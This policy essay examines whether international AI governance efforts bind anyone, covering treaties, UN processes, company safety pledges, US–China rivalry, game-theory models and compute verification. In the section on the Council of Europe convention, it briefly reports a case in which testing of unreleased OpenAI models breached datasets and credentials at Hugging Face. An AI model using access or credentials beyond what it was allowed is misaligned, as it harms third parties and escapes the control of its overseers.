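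In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announces Britain as coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The British and American institutes had already dropped "Safety" from their own names. The British one replaced it with "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

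The network's narrower scope matters more than the lost word. At the Seoul summit, leaders had suggested that the institutes might monitor harms and safety incidents and share information about particular models. The network's recent output is about how to test models. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) summarises its first joint guidance, which came out around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, some twenty months after the launch. The guidance tells outside evaluators how to choose a benchmark that fits the question, how to record settings so that others can compare results, and how much effort to put into drawing out a model's best performance. Evaluators who try only briefly may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous.

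This work is useful but unglamorous, and still partly about safety. For example, Canada's institute published advice on what evaluators should disclose and what to withhold, such as test data on chemical or biological weapons. Next, the network plans to work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

### Whether this counts as progress

The best argument that it does is that two governments cannot agree to restrict models above a certain level of danger if their experts test for danger in different ways and get different answers. The governments also need to see the risks in roughly the same way. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2026 dialogue saw views on AI risks converging across international meetings, partly because of Bengio's report and a newer one from a UN panel. The Bletchley governments had hoped for this effect, but people who attend such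 dialogues are unusually likely to have read both reports, so this is weak evidence about what ministers think.

The nuclear test ban is also a useful precedent here. Shortly before the negotiations began, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed within two months on a system of monitoring stations to detect tests. Their meeting banned nothing, but it served its purpose by giving the diplomats a starting point.

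The same precedent also supports the sceptics. The governments took years longer to agree than the scientists, and their partial ban left out underground tests because the two sides could not settle how to inspect them. Shared knowledge made rules possible but did not create the will to adopt them. The AI summits have already had one chance to turn shared knowledge into rules. In Seoul the ministers wrote of the need to "translate our collective understanding" into measures against severe risks. The thresholds were supposed to be the start, but the work stopped there.

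The network's guidance has the same limit. It helps evaluators find out whether a model is dangerous, but it does not oblige developers to act on the results. Countries also do not fully share the work of evaluation. In July 2026, the month of the network's meeting in Seoul, a Chinese state research academy launched its own international initiative on evaluating AI models and invited organisations everywhere to pool their tests. If the two efforts diverge, Washington and Beijing could end up arguing over two sets of results.

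On this evidence, the summits made some progress in building institutions but little or none on rules for frontier AI. The value of those institutions may depend on whether there is a crisis. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments would then have little time to commission research, so an existing report and a tested way of measuring danger could save them months. They would still have to negotiate the rules, and China would come to the network's methods as an outsider.

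## Which treaties, UN processes and company pledges bind anyone

In Kommersant's summary, the AI100 panel dismissed the texts from the talks as having "neither legal force nor normative effect". That criticism applies most easily to the summit declarations. Governments have also written an AI treaty, passed UN resolutions, set up a scientific panel and founded an international organisation, and 20 AI companies have signed a safety pledge. Legal force does not guarantee that anyone checks compliance or that behaviour changes. The one treaty about how AI is used has changed little so far, while the company pledge, which created no legal duty, had visible effects within a year.

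### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join. The United States, under Joe Biden, signed on the first day, as did Britain, Israel and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China has not signed.

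The Council of Europe treaty (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to protect human rights and democratic processes where AI affects them. It also sets duties on transparency, on identifying AI-generated content and on accountability for harm. The word "maintain" allows a government that thinks its existing laws are good enough to ratify the convention and change nothing. This is by design, since the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) presents the treaty as a common framework for applying existing legal obligations.

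The exemptions cover much of what people worry about with frontier AI. The convention does not apply to national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

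That last exemption is a problem because some of the danger comes before release. At the July 2026 dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant cited a recent case in which OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models had breached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The convention would cover such a case only if the test threatened human rights, a criterion poorly suited to security breaches.

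Governments must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, including companies, they can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and they must declare which. Norway chose the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would rely on its own AI Act, so its ratification adds little to what companies there already had to do.

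SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who finds the convention's principles so broad and full of caveats that this "raises serious questions about their legal certainty and effective enforceability". Her criticism is hard to answer when applied to the exemptions. Broad duties are more normal, because a framework convention is meant to be a base for narrower agreements. The UN's 1992 climate convention set no binding emission targets for individual countries, and the Kyoto Protocol added them five years later.

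The convention is not yet in force, so the question of enforcement is premature. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to a legal article titled *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry of the same title listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot bind anyone before early 2027.

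Signing carries a weak duty under general treaty law not to defeat a treaty's purpose, until the signatory makes clear that it will not join. For the US, joining would normally take a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and an administration that rejects global governance of AI seems very unlikely to ask for one. Once the convention is in force, the parties will have to report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done. The convention has no inspectors or court of its own.

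### The UN resolutions, the panel and the dialogue

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China proposed the second, in July, on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's text. This was a high point of agreement between them, but Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and neither text required either country to restrict any model. Nobody checks compliance, and it is hard to think of conduct that would breach either resolution.

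The Assembly went further on 26 August 2025, when it created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2025), the stated aims were to support sustainable development and narrow the digital divide. Iraq spoke for the G77 and China, a large group of developing countries, and stressed sovereignty and fair access to AI. Denmark spoke for the EU and emphasised shared knowledge and help for developing countries. Neither speaker presented the new bodies as a way to restrain AI developers.

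The panel has 40 members. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026, while China and most US allies voted in favour. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 gives governments nothing to comply with. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, it makes no policy recommendations, which the co-chairs thought would politicise the evidence.

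The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and was open to all 193 UN member states. Its sessions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who talked about adoption and economic growth. The EU warned against a race to the bottom.

Some participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The Assembly has provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year mandate. According to the panel's report, the size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles about every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow roughly three- to sixfold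 between the two sessions.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has now ratified an AI treaty and the United States has not, although this treaty is more about an organisation than about AI. Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that is meant to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

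Eight more countries signed at the end of July, among them Iran and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision published by Xinhua (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first country to ratify and that there were 38 founding members, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. Adding the eight to the original 29 gives 37, so the total of 38 fits if the 29 did not include China.

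Participants in the July dialogue said that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more of an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments. The claim about African members is wrong. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which cites Reuters, counts 10 African states among the first signatories, about a third of the total. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo joined a week after the dialogue.

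A better criticism of WAICO is its lack of commitments. Guo described its work as practical cooperation and capacity-building, mainly for the Global South. The ministry's account of the agreement includes no limits on what a member's companies may build and no provision for inspecting them. Unless the agreement contains much more than that, a country could comply fully while its companies developed AI as fast as they liked.

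A body backed by a treaty can take on new duties over time. The International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1957 largely to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy. It became the inspector of most countries' nuclear material only after it was given that role under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. WAICO will have a headquarters and presumably a staff, which the summit series still lacks. It is unclear whether China would ever want WAICO to inspect anyone.

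### Military AI

Support for declarations on military AI has declined. The main series of conferences is REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The United States and China both endorsed its first text, in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries endorsed the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

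The United States also launched its own declaration in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed, but not China. It covers legal reviews of weapons, training for the people who use them, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this was already Pentagon policy, so signing it required little change from the United States. Like the REAIM texts, the declaration has no means of verification.

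A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons sets the more specific rules for American forces. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and an end to government contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The directive binds the officers under it, but the government can rewrite it at any time, so a rival cannot count on it. Company restrictions are another possible source of restraint, but a company that imposes them could now lose its government business.

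The Geneva Conventions bind the United States and China whatever technology they fight with, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI. But those rules cover how armies treat people in war, and they do little about the risk that one side deploys an unreliable system early because it fears that the other side will.

### What companies promised in Seoul

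At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model came close to one. They agreed to publish this as a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. On paper, this is a much stronger promise than any government has made about frontier AI, but each company chooses its own thresholds and could keep the promise by setting them high.

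METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by the end of 2025. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories, was not one of the 12.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge did not prompt those. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in early February 2025, just as the pledge's deadline arrived. They might have written something eventually, but it is unlikely that all three finished in the same fortnight by coincidence. This is probably the clearest case of a text from the AI summits changing what anyone did, and it contradicts the stronger version of the panel's claim, that the texts haven't even changed expectations.

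The frameworks are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Few companies had put numbers on the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. The criteria are stricter than the Seoul pledge, so a low score does not prove that a company broke the pledge, and a company with a weak framework can still claim to have kept it.

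No official body checks compliance, so researchers, journalists and politicians do it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching the Seoul commitments because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without the promised safety information, which came weeks later. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and nothing further happened. Outsiders also have trouble judging compliance. Participants in the July 2026 dialogue complained that they could see little of how the leading companies manage risk internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish.

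By May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Trump's executive order of June 2026 separately lets developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models. This is also voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

Companies can also change their frameworks. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That may be reasonable, but it makes OpenAI's promise depend on the behaviour of competitors that may not have made a similar promise.

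### Many forums, few demands

| Instrument | Date | United States | China | Legal force | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Opened for signature September 2024 | Signed, not ratified | Not signed | Treaty, not yet in force | Reports to the other parties, once in force |
| General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI | March and July 2024 | Proposed one, co-sponsored the other | Proposed one, co-sponsored the other | None | None |
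| UN scientific panel | Created August 2025 | Voted against its members | Voted for its members | None | No duties to check |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session July 2026 | Took part at working level | Took part | None | No duties to check |
| WAICO agreement | Signed July 2026 | Not a member | Founder, first to ratify | Treaty that founds an organisation | None announced |
| REAIM declarations | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Endorsed the first two | Endorsed the first | None | None |
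| US declaration on military AI | 2023 | Author | Not endorsed | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | Most leading developers signed | Zhipu signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not | None | Researchers, press and politicians |

Neither of the treaties in the table has both countries in it. The texts that both governments supported demand almost nothing of them.

Standards can end up close to the minimum without any government acting in bad faith, partly because there are so many forums. A government that dislikes the terms in one forum can join another that asks for less, and still tell its voters and allies that it is taking part in AI governance. Organisers who want many members, as India did in New Delhi, therefore have a reason to ask for little.

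The United States and China now each have a forum built around their own priorities. The American one is Pax Silica, an initiative launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. Its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, when the United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth. Participants in the July dialogue said that many members mainly want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. Several participants weren't sure what the initiative had to offer, and some worried that Pax Silica and WAICO together would encourage governments to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

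Several governments have avoided choosing a side. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. This approach is sensible for a small country that wants chips from one side and cheap models from the other, and it has few drawbacks because no forum bars its members from joining the others.

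*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues by contrast that AI governance is moving from fragmented parallel processes towards a system centred on the UN. It also says that competition between the great powers is making fragmentation worse, and attributes part of this to export controls and technology alliances. The two claims are hard to reconcile. The study cites a declaration by the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes China, Russia and Brazil. The declaration rejects duplication in AI governance and calls for the UN to be at the centre. All three countries have since joined WAICO, which is independent of the UN. China's position would be easier to defend if WAICO only built capacity and left rule-making to the UN, but its founding agreement also covers "global governance".

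Overlap is also useful, because countries that belong to several bodies can carry information between them, and a disagreement about military AI in one need not hold up work on child safety in another. One participant in the July dialogue thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies instead of writing new rules. That could work for many subjects, but it is a poor fit for frontier AI, where most of the players that matter come from two countries and neither country takes directions from the UN.

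### When voluntary rules harden into law

Non-binding commitments on AI can still matter, because a lot of international law began that way. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on how governments should share information about radioactive releases that cross borders. Few people paid attention. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments had turned the idea into a binding convention on early notification, and both the United States and the Soviet Union had signed it.

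Non-binding documents on AI have similarly begun to shape binding law, mostly at the national level. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This turns a central promise from Seoul into a legal requirement. Tanner and colleagues report that the law's rules on incident reporting draw on the non-binding *International AI Safety Report*, and that the report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) also appear in Chinese AI law. The Council of Europe's convention defines an AI system in almost the same words that the OECD had already adopted for its voluntary principles.

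Not every voluntary text becomes a treaty. At the 1992 Rio summit, governments adopted principles on forests because they could not agree on a treaty, and 34 years later there is still no global one. Developing countries with large forests, including Malaysia, had resisted binding limits on how they used their own land. The nuclear notification convention was easier to agree on because it only required governments to tell each other about accidents, which was a small burden and protected all of them.

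A duty to report serious AI incidents would be much like the notification convention. California and New York have already coordinated on what counts as an incident, and the G7 leaders discussed incident sharing in June 2026. A limit on how capable a model may become is closer to the forest case, because the United States and China would have to give up the most and either can refuse.

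## How US–China rivalry works against an agreement

The United States and China each see AI as a "contest that they must win", according to Kommersant's summary of the AI100 report, and this is one reason either might refuse a limit on frontier AI. The US government has put this in writing in almost the same words. China's government also wants to come out ahead, but it describes this aim differently at home and abroad. Rivals that want to win can still accept limits if the contest itself frightens them and each can catch the other cheating.

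### What each government says about winning

In the foreword to the White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The diplomatic goals listed in the government's web version include exporting American AI to allies, countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and enforcing chip export controls more strictly, but the list does not include an agreement with China. The White House also wants research on controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for national security risks. But in September 2026 Trump was still saying that the nation that leads on AI "wins" and that efforts to regulate it would help China, according to ABC News.

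In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI", according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), in the state-run China Daily, uses softer English for the same speech: "gain a first-mover advantage and secure a competitive edge". The Chinese word *youshi* can mean either "advantage" or "superiority", so the difference may reflect the translators' choices. Xi also called AI an international public good and wanted broadly accepted global rules as soon as possible, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*.

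China's economic plan for 2026 to 2030 also mixes competition with cooperation. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government intends to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", found the World AI Cooperation Organization and build a system for managing AI risks. The plan's reference to "fierce international competition" is about China's development as a whole, not AI. Still, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa found striking similarities to the American plan. Both governments want to speed up AI and treat it as crucial to strategic competition. The Chinese plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in its predecessor.

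Beijing gives foreigners a different message. A spokesperson said AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026). Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026) reports that in August the ministry objected to American demands that countries choose a side, and urged everyone to abandon zero-sum thinking. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and so has good reason to discourage talk of dominance, which makes these statements weak evidence of what it would do if it were ahead.

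The panel's criticism applies literally to Washington's documents but more loosely to Beijing's, because China's leaders write about gaining advantages, mostly in using AI, rather than about a race with a finish line.

### Whether there is one race

Some observers doubt that the two countries are competing for the same thing. Brookings' June 2026 podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* discusses their differing strategies, and Rapley (2026) makes this argument in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*. American companies are pursuing the most capable models with the best chips, while China is trying to get cheap, open models adopted widely. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that Chinese officials treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, as worth exploring but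 not as something to stake the future on. The five-year plan gives AGI a modest mention, and the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention it.

If this is right, an agreement should be easier to reach than it looks, because a government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals gives up little by accepting a limit on the most dangerous models.

But Chinese companies are also working at the frontier. DeepSeek's chief executive has said publicly that AGI is the goal, and Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Beyond the AI race* (2026), a commentary carried by the Tsinghua University institute CISS, argues against framing AI as a rivalry, yet it cites a new model from the start-up Moonshot AI as a sign that China is no longer merely catching up.

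One government can also start a race on its own. If Washington believes that Beijing is racing, it has a reason to race too, and Beijing then has to respond. Having different goals makes the contest less intense but does not remove the fear of falling behind.

### Why a government might race even when it fears the result

A simple game shows how this fear works. Each country can restrain its frontier developers or let them race. The numbers below, which are made up for illustration, show how good each outcome is for one country.

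| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| It restrains alone | 1 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. Promises don't help, because each country does better by breaking them.

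The trust dilemma assumes that racing is dangerous for everyone, including a country that races alone. Racing alone (worth 3) is therefore worse than joint restraint (4), so neither government wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word. But restraining alone (0) is the worst outcome, so each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose a government thinks the other will restrain with probability *q*. Restraint is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, because the outcome when both race is worth 2. Restraint is the better choice if *q* is above two-thirds. Two governments that both prefer a joint halt will still race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to go along.

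A lot of the disagreement about AI diplomacy is about which column is closer to the truth. Someone who expects the winner to control its own AI will probably choose the prisoner's dilemma, while someone who expects the winner to lose control will choose the trust dilemma. Reassurance can be enough to get cooperation in the trust dilemma, but the prisoner's dilemma requires some penalty for cheating.

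### What the published models assume

Researchers have built more detailed versions of both games. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing for safety makes a country less secure if its rival carries on, and both cut safety to the minimum. This conclusion follows from a formula that has no term for a catastrophe that hurts both countries, which is what people who favour an agreement worry about. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma, with two stable outcomes in which both countries cooperate or both race.

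In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between two states whose incentives depend on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how uncertain the technology is and how harmful a loss of control would be. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states see the potential harm as great enough, both pause. If they see it as small, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, either both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses and the follower races in the hope of overtaking it. The last outcome is a problem for proposals that the United States stop first.

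Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium now, but think that room is growing because people increasingly see AI as dangerous. Their evidence includes opinion polls and open letters signed by researchers. In one poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence of what Trump or Xi believes, and their beliefs matter most in the model. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a moratorium.

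In an early model by Armstrong and colleagues, which the paper summarises, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely, because a country that can see how close the race is has more reason to cut corners. This result is awkward for supporters of transparency, since it may be safer for governments to check whether a rival is keeping a limit than to publish how capable its best models are.

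### How good detection has to be

Verification can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries agree to restraint and one secretly cheats. The other detects the cheating with probability *p* and immediately responds by racing, which leaves the cheater with a payoff of 2. If the cheating goes undetected, the cheater gets 4. Cheating is therefore worth 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 2*p*, on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3. Neither country gains by cheating if *p* is at least one-half.

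Detection also reduces how much trust a country needs. Suppose a country in the trust dilemma has a 50% chance of detecting that its rival is racing and responding in time. Restraint against a racing rival is then worth 1 on average instead of 0, so the country needs to think the rival only 50% likely to restrain, down from 67%. If the rival is equally good at detection, that threshold falls to 40%, because racing alone is then worth 2.5 on average instead of 3.

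In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, works out a fuller version for a pause in frontier development. In its main example, a chance of about 32% of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating. The figure is lower than one-half because Gan chose different payoffs, with more to lose from a renewed race and less to gain from cheating. No evidence shows which payoffs are right, as Gan acknowledges for the most important of them. Still, the example shows that inspectors need not be nearly perfect to deter cheating. But a 32% chance of detection only makes cheating a losing choice on average, and a government that cheated anyway would get away with it about 68% of the time.

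The most generous assumption in the simple version is that a secret programme starts at once. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would then need 12 months to catch a leader that stayed paused. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. It would need only 8.6 months if it started one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The shorter the catch-up time, the more intensive inspections have to be and the more the agreement costs.

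After about 19 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, the pause would never begin. The prospects are also worse when the two countries are nearly equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months.

These dates depend on the inputs and are not forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers, and it suggests that a pause on training alone is a poor design. An agreement would probably last longer if it also limited the growth in chips.

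### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors need to confirm that declared chips are doing what their owner says, and that the owner has no undeclared chips.

The paper describes six ways to detect cheating, each of which could in principle work on its own. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start on these soon, but whistleblowing works only if someone involved is willing to talk, and interviews work only if staff can't lie convincingly. The technical methods could be more precise, but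 Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. Chip features would also require each side to trust hardware that the other might have tampered with.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way around that problem for training runs and other declared work. An inspector's equipment captures all traffic into and out of a data centre and stores a timestamped hash of it, a short code that identifies the data without revealing them. The operator must later show, if the inspector asks, that the declared work matches the stored codes. The method would make it harder to lie about a known data centre, but it wouldn't help with one the inspector doesn't know about.

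*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, identifies hidden data centres as the weakest point in verifying an agreement. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies control key steps in making them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for printing the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three companies make the specialised memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

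Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. But Epoch's catalogue of large data centres, which helps show where the chips are, covers only 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for.

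How easily inspectors could find a data centre depends on its size, which the study measures in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022:

| Size in H100 equivalents | Power use | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

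One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. This was a single study with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But these figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide the data centres. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with computing power equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

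Whether 10,000 chips are enough to matter depends on the limit set on training. If each chip ran at 40% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. The study lists four proposals with strict limits on training. Two would prohibit a run of that size, with limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, and the other two would allow it, with limits of 10²⁷. A generous limit is therefore much easier to verify than a strict one. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so the limit would have to keep falling, towards training runs too small for inspectors to detect.

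Inspectors might instead try to verify limits on research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to do this, and acknowledges that such work could also guide evaders. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check each other's enforcement at home, and what should happen after a violation. The simple game assumes an immediate response, so it addresses neither problem.

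Inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn secrets that help them compete with it. Methods that preserve confidentiality, like the stored codes, are meant to prevent this, but nobody has tested them between hostile governments. Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect. If governments think that risk is high, the model is too optimistic.

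### Chip export controls and smuggling

The United States began large-scale restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022. American officials see the controls as a way to keep their lead, while officials in Beijing see them as an attempt to hold China back. The controls have also strengthened the case in China for doing without American technology. China's finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage when officials compare bids, according to Charles Sun in the DigiChina forum, and Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips.

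This could make an agreement harder to verify as well as harder to reach. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them, and nearly all of them are in the United States or countries friendly to it. As China builds up its own supply chain, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories too. The problem is not yet urgent, since Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today.

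Chip smuggling creates a more immediate problem. US prosecutors charged several people in 2025 with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. Smuggled chips are probably among the hardest to trace, because their owners have reason to hide them. Any agreement that began with both sides declaring their chips would require Chinese companies to admit that they bought some of them in violation of US law. The US government would have to offer an amnesty or accept a false declaration.

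The controls may also help an agreement. In Gan's model, anything that slows the follower's own research gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly wrote in a September 2026 essay that slowing AI down globally would require cooperation with China and that the United States should keep its chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", ABC News reported, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

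The argument makes sense from the American side, but from China's perspective, a pause that kept the export controls in place would lock it into second place, so Beijing would need something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest a possible trade in which the United States could replace bans on whole countries with narrower limits if it could verify how exported chips were used. The verification technology is still unfinished.

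### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Paganini (2026) points out in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that the technique is legitimate and widely used, and companies often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

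OpenAI and Anthropic made such accusations early in 2026, and the White House followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments. China's foreign ministry called the claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

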